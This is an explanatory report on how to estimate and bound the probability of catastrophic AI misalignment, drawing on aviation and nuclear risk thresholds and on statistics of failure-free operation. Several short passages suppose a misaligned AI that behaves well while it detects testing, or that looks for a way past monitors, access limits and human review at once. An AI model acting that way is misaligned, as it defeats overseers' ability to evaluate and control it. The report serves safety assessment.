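# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI misalignment without a failure record

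## What a numerical tolerance claim says and why misalignment has no base rate

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The field exists because developers train a large neural network on data and on feedback about its behaviour, rather than writing its aims line by line, so its aims may differ from the intended ones. Most such differences do little harm. Some researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do catastrophic harm, and they disagree widely about how probable that is.

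Regulators of other dangerous technologies set risk thresholds, which are limits fixed in advance on the probability they will accept of a harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and suggest that AI companies and their regulators start to define such limits for AI. They also call present estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", and a limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it.

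### The harm in question

Catastrophic misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and thereby causes mass death, extinction or a lasting loss of human control. The system need not be hostile. In *Germansplaining*, a column on a talk by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Koch retells one of Russell's examples, in which a machine ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible might induce tumours in the whole population to run its trials in parallel.

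The outcomes in the definition differ in ways that affect how they can be counted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all realistic means of steering their civilisation. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, because institutions could hand over one decision after another until they had no way to take them back. Unlike a plane crash, this kind of loss of control might have no specific date.

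Misuse differs from misalignment in that a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon may be using an AI system that works exactly as its developers built it. Misuse also has some history. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001. An analyst can list such attacks, ask how many would-be attackers failed because they lacked knowledge, and estimate how far an AI system would change the odds. The data are thin, but they give the estimate a starting point. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires such a weapon. An increase like that presupposes a baseline, and misalignment has none. Public debate tends to blur the two risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that "doom" is a catch-all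 for weaponised AI and for systems that slip beyond human control.

### The parts of a tolerance claim

A numerical tolerance claim is a claim, held with a stated confidence, that the probability of catastrophe per stated unit of exposure is below a risk threshold. For example, the maker of a household gas boiler might claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a fatal carbon monoxide poisoning is below one in a million per boiler-year. The harm is a death, so a headache does not count. The unit of exposure is one boiler running for one year, the threshold is one in a million, and the 95% is the probability that the claim itself is true.

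In symbols, let *p* be the true probability of the harm per unit, *L* the limit and *c* the confidence. The maker then asserts that

Pr(*p* < *L*) ≥ *c*.

The claim puts one probability inside another. The inner one, *p*, describes boilers, and the outer one, *c*, describes how much the maker knows about them. A maker could be 99% confident of a loose limit and only 60% confident of a strict one.

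Statements about AI risk often leave the harm, the hazard or the exposure unit undefined. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what could be *similarly* bad to extinction, and complains that "AI" is no better defined as a hazard. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that failure is easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to, but that people use general AI systems in countless ways, so the possible harms are just as various. Some estimates also omit the exposure unit. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects researchers' estimates of the probability of human extinction, including Geoffrey Irving's of about 50%, with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams's of 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because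 only one of these has a time horizon, we can't tell from the numbers which man is more worried.

The boiler also illustrates the difference between chance and epistemic uncertainty, which are often confused. Suppose the maker knows that *p* is exactly one in a million and that 20 million of these boilers are in use. About 20 people will die in an average year, perhaps 14 in one year and 27 in another, and no amount of study would let the maker predict which houses will be affected. This variation between repeated trials is due to chance. Suppose instead that a supplier may have shipped faulty seals, in which case *p* is one in ten thousand. The seals are already either sound or faulty, but the maker doesn't know which. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and someone could remove it by inspecting the seals.

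Percentages for AI catastrophe mostly express uncertainty about an unknown fact, such as whether a particular seal is faulty, rather than how often chance would produce a catastrophe. Whether current training methods would give a far more capable system dangerous aims depends largely on the methods themselves, and researchers don't yet know the answer. Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

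### The limits proposed for AI

The best-known numerical limit comes from Russell, who reaches it by comparison with nuclear power. He told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if people will accept a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. That is ten to a hundred times stricter, because extinction is worse than a meltdown. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Russell gave a similar limit, "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", in pre-trial testimony of December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, this time by comparison with the background risk from asteroids.

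This is a judgement about orders of magnitude, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure. The starting point varies between accounts. In Koch's account of the Munich talk, the accepted meltdown risk is one in a million a year, ten times higher, while the limit for extinction is still one in 100 million. Russell also gives no rule for how much stricter a limit should become as the harm grows. As a crude check, a risk of one in 100 million per year across about 8 billion people comes to 80 expected deaths a year, and one in a billion comes to eight. By that measure the limit is not excessively strict. But the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and Benthall, who is critical of extinction talk, counts the maximal exposure as all human life until the sun burns out. Someone who includes those lives will want a far smaller number. Russell himself told Handelsblatt that the acceptable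 level for extinction would presumably be "zero", which is understandable, but no amount of testing could show that a system meets that limit.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers another way to set a limit, based on the probability of catastrophe that a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. That limit depends on how large the benefits are, whereas Russell starts from risks that people already live with.

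For comparison, Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability of catastrophic harm at 25%, Elon Musk of xAI at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. The harm differs somewhat from Russell's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes many outcomes short of extinction.

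### Per year, per release, per query

Sources differ on how far such percentages exceed the limit. Whitworth quotes Russell as saying that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In Koch's column the factor is ten million. The larger factor is 10% divided by one in 100 million, but the 10% covers an unstated period while the limit covers a year. Spread evenly over a decade, 10% is about 1.05% a year, roughly a million times the limit. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times the limit. Russell's smaller factors would therefore fit a horizon of between ten and a hundred years, though he names none. The gap is enormous on any of these readings, but it is a hundred times larger if the 10% covers one year than if it covers a century.

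The choice of unit matters even more when someone tries to apply a limit to a particular product. Take one in 100 million per year and suppose, for the sake of round numbers, that people send AI systems a billion queries a day, or *N* = 365 billion a year. Let *q* be the probability that a single query leads to catastrophe, the same for every query and independent of the rest. The probability of at least one catastrophe in the year is

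1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *q* when that product is small.

Setting *N* × *q* equal to one in 100 million gives a *q* of about 2.7 in a hundred billion billion. A limit of one in a billion *per query* would permit an average of one catastrophe a day, even though it uses the same number as the aviation rule and sounds just as strict.

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption of independence is doubtful. If training has given a model dangerous aims, every copy shares them, so millions of queries are dangerous together, whereas without such aims perhaps none are. The model release is therefore a more natural unit than the query for this kind of fault. If 20 comparable releases a year share the annual limit equally, the limit for each is one in two billion. But a claim per release has to cover the model's whole period of service, including any tools its users later connect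 to it. Neither unit covers what a model might do inside the company before it is released to customers.

A claim about risk per year must also specify whose systems it covers. Russell speaks of what the human race would accept, so his limit applies to all AI systems together. If ten developers each kept their own annual risk just below one in 100 million, humanity could face a total annual risk of nearly one in ten million.

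### Why there is no base rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a known number of comparable cases. The boiler maker can calculate one by dividing deaths by boiler-years. For catastrophic misalignment, the count of events is zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that there is no standard method for estimating existential risk from AI, and that estimates rely on theoretical argument and expert judgement about scenarios that have never occurred.

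Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a new type of airliner before any has crashed, using the known reliability of its parts and the record of similar aircraft. AI developers have no equivalent list of parts with known reliability. Asked in his testimony whether there was a reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, Russell called it very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". In Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he makes the same point by imagining an aviation industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers and tells the regulator it cannot guarantee anything because it does not know how the birds work.

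A record of similar cases is just as hard to obtain, because it is unclear which cases are similar. Boilers of a given type are much alike, but each new AI model comes out of a new training run and usually has greater abilities than its predecessor. Those abilities might turn a harmless flaw into a catastrophic one, so years without incident from a model that could not have seized control are weak evidence about a model that could. Even cases involving the same model can differ. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what such systems can do depends on the prompt, their tools and the other systems around them.

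The severity of the event is another reason misalignment has no base rate. After a fatal poisoning, inspectors examine the boiler and the maker corrects both the design and the estimate. Extinction would leave nobody to do either. Anyone able to consult a record of human extinctions will find none in it, however high the risk was. After a permanent loss of control, people could record the event but could do little about the next one. This reason applies less to a disaster that killed millions but left institutions standing, because survivors could learn from it.

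Counting test results towards a base rate assumes that tests and real use are comparable. This is reasonable for a boiler, which burns gas the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room. But a capable AI system may detect signs that it is being tested, and one whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Even if not every system did this, the assumption could fail for the systems that matter most.

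AI systems often fail in small ways, but Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason for caution about extrapolating from those failures to the probability of a catastrophe. For an initial failure to lead to an existential outcome, the harm has to spread, and attempts to intervene and recover have to fail. Evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a number on the whole chain.

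People who want a number have used several things in place of the missing frequency, including the record of operation without catastrophe so far, bounds from red teaming (deliberately searching for situations in which a system behaves badly), and experts' combined probability estimates. Others model the sequences of events that could end in disaster, or assess how much confidence a structured argument for a system's safety deserves.

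## How aviation and nuclear power justify their numbers

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours goes back to Concorde. Its history is in an appendix to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance in which the US Federal Aviation Administration explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these, and reasoned that the systems of a new aircraft should together cause fewer than one in ten million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard at once, which was impractical. So the officials assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potential system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

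10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The accident rate came from experience, the 10% was a rough guess, and the figure of 100 possible failures was chosen for convenience. The European version of the rules, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, describes the figure of about 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such possible failures, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the total allowed risk.

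Each share applies to a *failure condition*, which is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which faults cause it. The FAA classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The regulation itself requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and one in a billion is the numerical guideline for that phrase.

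Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, the chance that a failure condition at the limit ever occurs is about 0.1. (The arithmetic works if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, which gives the fleet 100 million hours.) They think this requirement is reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have ten catastrophes on average. Ten crashes would be obvious, so experience can check the total of one in ten million per hour. It can't check the limit for a single condition, because a fleet would most likely see no such failure whether it met that limit or missed it by a factor of five.

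The FAA has kept its probability values because aircraft designed under them and their accompanying rules have been acceptably safe in service. It denies that the values are goals for the accident rate. The strictest of the rules is that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. A long clean record doesn't exempt a part from this rule. The FAA wrote in the previous edition of its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), that such experience "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

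### From component rates to a system failure

Since nobody can observe a rate of one in a billion directly, engineers calculate it with a fault tree. They start from the failure they want to rule out and work back to the faults in individual parts that could cause it. An OR gate joins faults that could each cause the failure alone, so their small probabilities add. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to cause it, so their probabilities multiply if the faults are independent.

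Take a control surface with a main actuator and a backup. The main actuator stops if its pump fails, which happens 0.6 times per million hours, or if its valve fails, which happens 0.4 times per million hours. The OR gate gives one failure per million hours. The backup fails once per 100,000 hours, but silently, and mechanics inspect it every 100 hours. Just before an inspection, the chance that it is already dead is about one in 1,000. The surface is lost only if the main actuator fails while the backup is dead, so the AND gate gives

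10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The component rates here are invented, but the last line is the FAA's example of a hidden fault and a second failure that together just meet the limit. The method is attractive because it does not require watching aircraft for billions of hours. Its inputs are failures of pumps, valves and backups, which happen often enough to count. The FAA acknowledges that such data are seldom precise, and accepts a result within a factor of three of the limit.

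Now suppose that one in 100 of the main actuator's failures comes from contaminated hydraulic fluid, which disables the backup as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens once per 100 million hours and raises the total risk to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the limit. Inspecting the backup every hour instead of every 100 hours would reduce the independent part of the risk to 10⁻¹¹, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁸.

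The main actuator fails once per million flight-hours, so to keep shared-cause failures to one per billion, no more than one in 1,000 of its failures may have a shared cause. Collecting 1,000 failures to see whether even one was shared would take a billion flight-hours. The fault tree seemed to avoid the need for that much observation only because it assumed the failures were independent.

Engineers therefore defend independence with physical arguments. They look at which equipment sits close together, what a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike could damage at once, and whether one maintenance error could affect both channels. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and the rule against catastrophic single failures applies. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but the proof still rests on engineers'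 judgement rather than measurement.

### Core damage, predicted and counted

Nuclear engineers use fault trees inside a larger calculation called probabilistic risk assessment. It begins with initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid. An event tree branches forward from each event according to whether each safety system works or fails. Some branches end with the reactor safely shut down and others with damage to its core. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

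For illustration, suppose a plant loses grid power once in 50 years. Its emergency diesel generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore power before the batteries run down one time in ten. This branch contributes

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year,

or one in 500,000. The figure for the diesels would come from a fault tree. The multiplication is valid only if one in 1,000 is the right figure for the diesels *on a day when the grid has failed*. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded the diesels. Analysts can put a higher figure in the tree for days like that, but only for the dependencies they have thought of.

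The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage, though not as a legal limit on each plant. The British limits instead cover the risk of death to a member of the public. Koessler and colleagues report that this risk is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Makers of new reactors calculate far lower frequencies of core damage. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the campaign group WISE International, cites one in 1.6 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR and one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000, in order to attack both figures. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting counted past core-melt accidents and arrived at one per 3,704 reactor-years, or four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for somewhat more than 20,000 reactor-years.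 If the count is still four, the frequency is about one in 5,000. Wider counts reach eight, which gives about one in 2,500. Analysts disagree over whether to include partial melting and small early plants, and over whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three. Rose and Sweeting had to use a newspaper's data and another researcher's list because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents.

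Whether the world's reactors have met the American benchmark depends on how accidents are counted. If the rate were exactly one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 20,000 reactor-years would bring two accidents on average. There would be a chance of about 14% of four or more, so a count of four is only weak evidence that the reactors missed the benchmark. The chance of eight or more would be about 0.1%, but that figure assumes accidents are independent, and three of the damaged cores were damaged by the same tsunami.

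The makers' figure for the EPR, one accident in 1.6 million reactor-years, depends almost entirely on the model. EPRs have run for a few dozen reactor-years at most, too few to confirm or refute the figure by counting accidents. The figure is far too low for the reactors that have actually run, since it would imply only about a 1.2% chance of even one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. But those accidents happened at older designs, which the figure isn't meant to cover.

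After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments put the frequency of major accidents far below the rate found by counting past accidents, and that none had predicted the sequence at Fukushima. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports the response of George Apostolakis, then a commissioner of the American nuclear regulator. He suspected that the first complaint came from an oversimplified analysis and the second from a misunderstanding of what the models are for. He has a point about the statistics, since a worldwide average is weak evidence about a particular plant. The paper adds that the regulator never bases a decision on the calculated figure alone.

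Stuart Russell's limit for AI starts from an accepted meltdown risk of one in ten million a year (one in a million in another account). Actual reactors have melted down hundreds or thousands of times more often than that, so his starting point is closer to what designers promise than to what the public has tolerated.

### The faults outside the calculation

Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break, but a design fault is present in every copy of the product from the first day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software never fails physically. A flawed program gives a wrong output whenever it receives the inputs that trigger the flaw, so only the inputs are random. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software was following its specification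 when it pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor.

In 1988 the FAA exempted software from the numerical method, so the best-known number in aviation safety never covered software. The FAA judged it infeasible to assess the number and kinds of errors left in a program after testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the exemption unreasonable in an industry that quantifies its other risks. They also warned against building the same functions in hardware instead. Statistics on component lifetimes and simple redundancy don't account for any design faults, and hardware complex enough to do the same job may be just as hard to validate.

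Redundancy offers less protection against design faults than against worn parts. An engineer can put two hydraulic pumps in separate compartments, with separate power supplies. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

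Butler and Finelli show how badly the assumption of independent failures can mislead an assessor. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, the rate of joint failure is over 300 times higher than calculated, and 100 years of testing would probably not reveal a single one.

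Regulators accept evidence about how developers made the software instead of a number. For a long time, the standard for this was DO-178B, from the American industry body RTCA. It grades software by how severe the effects of a failure would be. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers have to trace every requirement to code and to tests, have other people check much of the work, and run tests that exercise every decision in the program. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) similarly allows manufacturers to satisfy European rules by following DO-178 or its European equivalent. When a part such as a pump might break, "extremely improbable" refers to a probability. When Airbus objected to a proposed rule change, EASA explained that for development errors it translates the phrase into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A.

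Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall once paraphrasing the position behind DO-178B roughly as follows: a very low failure probability is necessary, but nobody can prove it in practice, so some other, insufficient method will do. Some readers called this a caricature. Others argued that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, certifying without a demonstration is correct. A third group rejects probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it makes accidents rarer, which is a claim about probability. They seem right, but there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures, so those who favor using probabilities can't supply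 the number either.

Reliability targets for nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong, have become stricter. Engineers measure these systems by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on an occasion when it has to act. The required figure was one in ten million for Sizewell B, a British plant of the 1990s, and one in a billion for the proposed UK version of the EPR. Littlewood and Strigini found no matching progress in methods for showing that a system meets such a figure.

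Aviation's numbers have gaps besides software. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of errors by flight crews or mechanics. It also exempts certain emergency-exit equipment from the numerical requirement, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It prescribes design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead.

### What AI developers lack, and what they have less of

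An AI developer has no accident rate to start from and no useful failure rates for parts. The British officials used guesses to divide up an observed accident rate, but no catastrophe from misaligned AI has been observed. The computers that run a model do have failure statistics, but a model with dangerous aims can do harm even when the hardware works. Training a model into the wrong aims is a design fault, a kind of fault that the numerical method left out even for aircraft.

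Other ingredients exist for AI in weaker form. Aviation's list of 100 failure conditions was arbitrary, but engineers can go through the functions of a particular aircraft and ask what happens if each one stops or malfunctions. The developer of a general-purpose AI system can list some dangerous outcomes in the same way, but has far less reason to think the list is complete.

AI developers can also build several barriers, such as a second model that monitors the first, limits on what the system can access, and human review of its actions. These barriers may fail somewhat independently, but the physical arguments for independence in an aircraft mostly don't apply to them. A monitor trained on similar data by the same company may have the same weaknesses as the model it watches, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes. A capable system with the wrong aims could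 also look for a way past all the barriers at once, which a physical fault such as contaminated hydraulic fluid can't do.

Where aviation can't quantify the chance of failure, it relies on prescribed development practice, which AI developers can follow only in part. The FAA expects developers to define all the requirements, validate that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. AI developers can write down how they want a model to behave and test whether it does, but they can't trace each requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it, as a programmer traces a requirement to lines of code. Aviation also has decades of safe flights by systems built to the same standard, and AI has no comparable record.

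When a new aircraft system lacks adequate data, the FAA lets manufacturers make their analysis extra conservative and relax it as evidence comes in from service. Service evidence for AI systems accumulates very quickly because so many people use them. How well that evidence supports a numerical claim depends on how much failure-free operation the claim requires and on whether the next model resembles the last.

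## What a record without catastrophe can show

A record with no failures in it still limits how often failures can be happening. Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing, and each run had the same unknown probability *p* of failure, independent of the others. The chance of so clean a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that escapes rejection satisfies

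(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. A boiler maker who wants to claim fewer than one fatal poisoning per million boiler-years therefore needs about three million boiler-years without a fatal poisoning.

The 95% confidence in this bound differs from the confidence in a tolerance claim. It means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. A tolerance claim needs the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible it was, before the boiler was first switched on, that the boiler was good. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions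 on both.

The public has used capable chatbots without a catastrophe for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The approximation is poor at *n* = 4, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of about 53% a year. Lowering the bound to Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without a catastrophe.

Counting queries instead of years does not tighten the bound on the risk. At a billion queries a day, one year without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of about eight in a trillion per query, but if the true probability were that high, the next year's queries would cause three catastrophes on average.

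### A billion hours to support a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach, which does give a probability for the event of interest. They ask how long a system will go on working, given that it has already worked for *t*₀ hours. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ and start with no preference among its possible values. A system with rate λ survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀), so a clean record makes high rates less plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over the rates that remain plausible gives

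R(*t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When the future running time *t* equals the failure-free time already observed, *t*₀, the probability of no failure during *t* is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an assessor must first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

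The alternative is to start with a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how confident an assessor must already be to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor must start with a probability of 46% in one of their examples and 49.9% in another, so the test adds four percentage points in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

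Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion with classical statistics. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the first failure takes ten billion hours on average. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from the first six bugs found in an experimental program and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Frequent faults appear first, so each repair removes less risk than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

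An AI developer running 100 million copies of a model at once would accumulate ten billion hours of operation in about four days. These hours would not be independent trials, because the copies share whatever aims training gave the model. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when there is doubt about whether tests are independent, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually *lose* confidence as tests without failures accumulate.

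A simplified example shows how a spotless record can be evidence that a system is bad. Suppose a system is either good, failing independently once in 10,000 runs, or bad, failing 5% of the time but in very long unbroken stretches. A good system would get through 50,000 runs without a failure less than 1% of the time. A bad one would do so about 95% of the time, provided the stretches are much longer than the test. A bad system is therefore more than 100 times as likely as a good one to produce a spotless record. A model that behaves well in ordinary conditions and badly in conditions that have not yet arisen would produce the same kind of record.

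### From one release to the next

The model release avoids part of this problem, since each release comes from a new round of training or at least a changed system. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development process by its past products. If the process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, each trial is independent with the same chance of success, and the assessor starts out ignorant of that chance, then the probability that the next product succeeds is

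(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 20 model releases without a catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1 in 22. Russell's limit, divided equally among 20 releases a year, is one in two billion per release. Lowering the estimate to that level would take about two billion releases without a catastrophe.

Few people would accept 1 in 22 as a serious estimate. It is this high partly because the formula gives the very first release (*n* = 0) an even chance of catastrophe. Someone who began at 1 in 100, as though 98 safe releases had already happened, would now be at 1 in 120. That is more believable, but almost all of the reassurance comes from the starting assumption, because the 20 real releases lowered the estimate only from 1% to 0.83%.

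In other ways the formula is too generous. Littlewood and Strigini count a product as a success if it meets its reliability requirement, which is much harder than not having failed yet. If each of 20 releases had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a million times the limit, there would still be a 99% chance that none of them caused one.

The formula also assumes that the releases are alike. Littlewood and Strigini expect that assumption to fail even for ordinary software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. For AI, the differences are worrying because earlier models may have been incapable of catastrophic harm. If only the last three of the 20 models were capable of it, the other 17 don't count as tests, and *n* = 3 gives a 1 in 5 chance of failure. If the next model is the first with some dangerous ability, *n* is zero and the formula returns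 its starting assumption. Developers may get better at alignment over time, which would make old releases a pessimistic guide, but the record can't show whether safety is improving faster than capability.

### Claiming only what an assessor can defend

The result depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief, and conservative Bayesian inference offers some protection against choosing it carelessly. The assessor asserts only what evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with those assertions, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

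Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a manufacturer aims to be 100 times safer, and an assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that it has succeeded. Nothing is known about the other 10%. The least favourable prior puts that 10% just above the human rate, where the car fails the requirement but is hardest to catch in a test. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the target and *p* the required limit, then the confidence after *n* clean miles is

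θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The assessor reaches 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after 69 million miles without a fatality. The 3/*n* rule requires 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

The 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so the saving is less impressive than it looks. By the same reasoning, someone 90% sure that AI comfortably meets a limit of one in 100 million a year would need about 75 million years without a catastrophe to become 95% sure. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the target ε, however long the test, because the assessor stated no beliefs about rates below ε.

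The same study asks how far a clean record carries over to a new version of the car. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all 69 million miles count. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million of its own. With 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed in the first place. In the least favourable case, the old car was excellent and the new one just misses the limit, so the old car's clean miles confirm its own quality and say nothing good about its successor. (The assessor has also given up the direct 90% belief about the target, which applied only to the old version.)

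Even for the same car, a safety record is much weaker evidence in a new season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car moving from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter driving adds almost nothing. An AI developer could perhaps defend high confidence that a minor update is no more dangerous than the previous model, but that claim is in dispute when the new model is much more capable.

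### Deploying in stages

Developers can also pursue a more modest goal than showing that the failure rate is tiny. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how much further operation a clean record justifies at an acceptable level of risk.

In their example, a manufacturer is 80% confident that its car's accident rate is so low that it hardly matters during a short trial, and it will accept a 10% chance of an accident in the next stage. Under the least favourable assumptions, the accident-free operation so far justifies up to three times as much further operation. One car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, the manufacturer has 13 accident-free vehicle-months, which justify 39 more, enough to keep nine cars on the road for over four months.

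The least favourable fault here is one of middling frequency. Let P be the initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record so far. The probability of a mishap over a further period as long as the record is

(1 − P)(*x* − *x*²) / [P + (1 − P)*x*].

If *x* is close to 1, the fault causes failures too rarely to matter soon, and if it is close to 0, the fault would already have caused one. When the initial doubt 1 − P is small, the worst value of *x* is one half, and next year's risk is at most a quarter of the initial doubt. So to keep that risk below one in 100 million after one clean year, an assessor must begin with a doubt of no more than four in 100 million, and evidence other than the clean year must justify that figure.

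Growing use shortens the period of further operation that a record can justify. Bishop and colleagues show that when a record justifies five times as much further operation as it contains, a fleet growing by a constant number of cars a month reaches that limit in about 1.45 times the period of the record. If use doubles at regular intervals, as can happen with a popular AI product, it reaches the limit after about 2.6 doublings, however long the record is.

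The method also assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes, and a single mishap destroys the accumulated confidence. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions suit a truck in a mine better than a car sold to the public and upgraded often. A car maker can survive the loss of confidence and start again, which would be impossible after an extinction.

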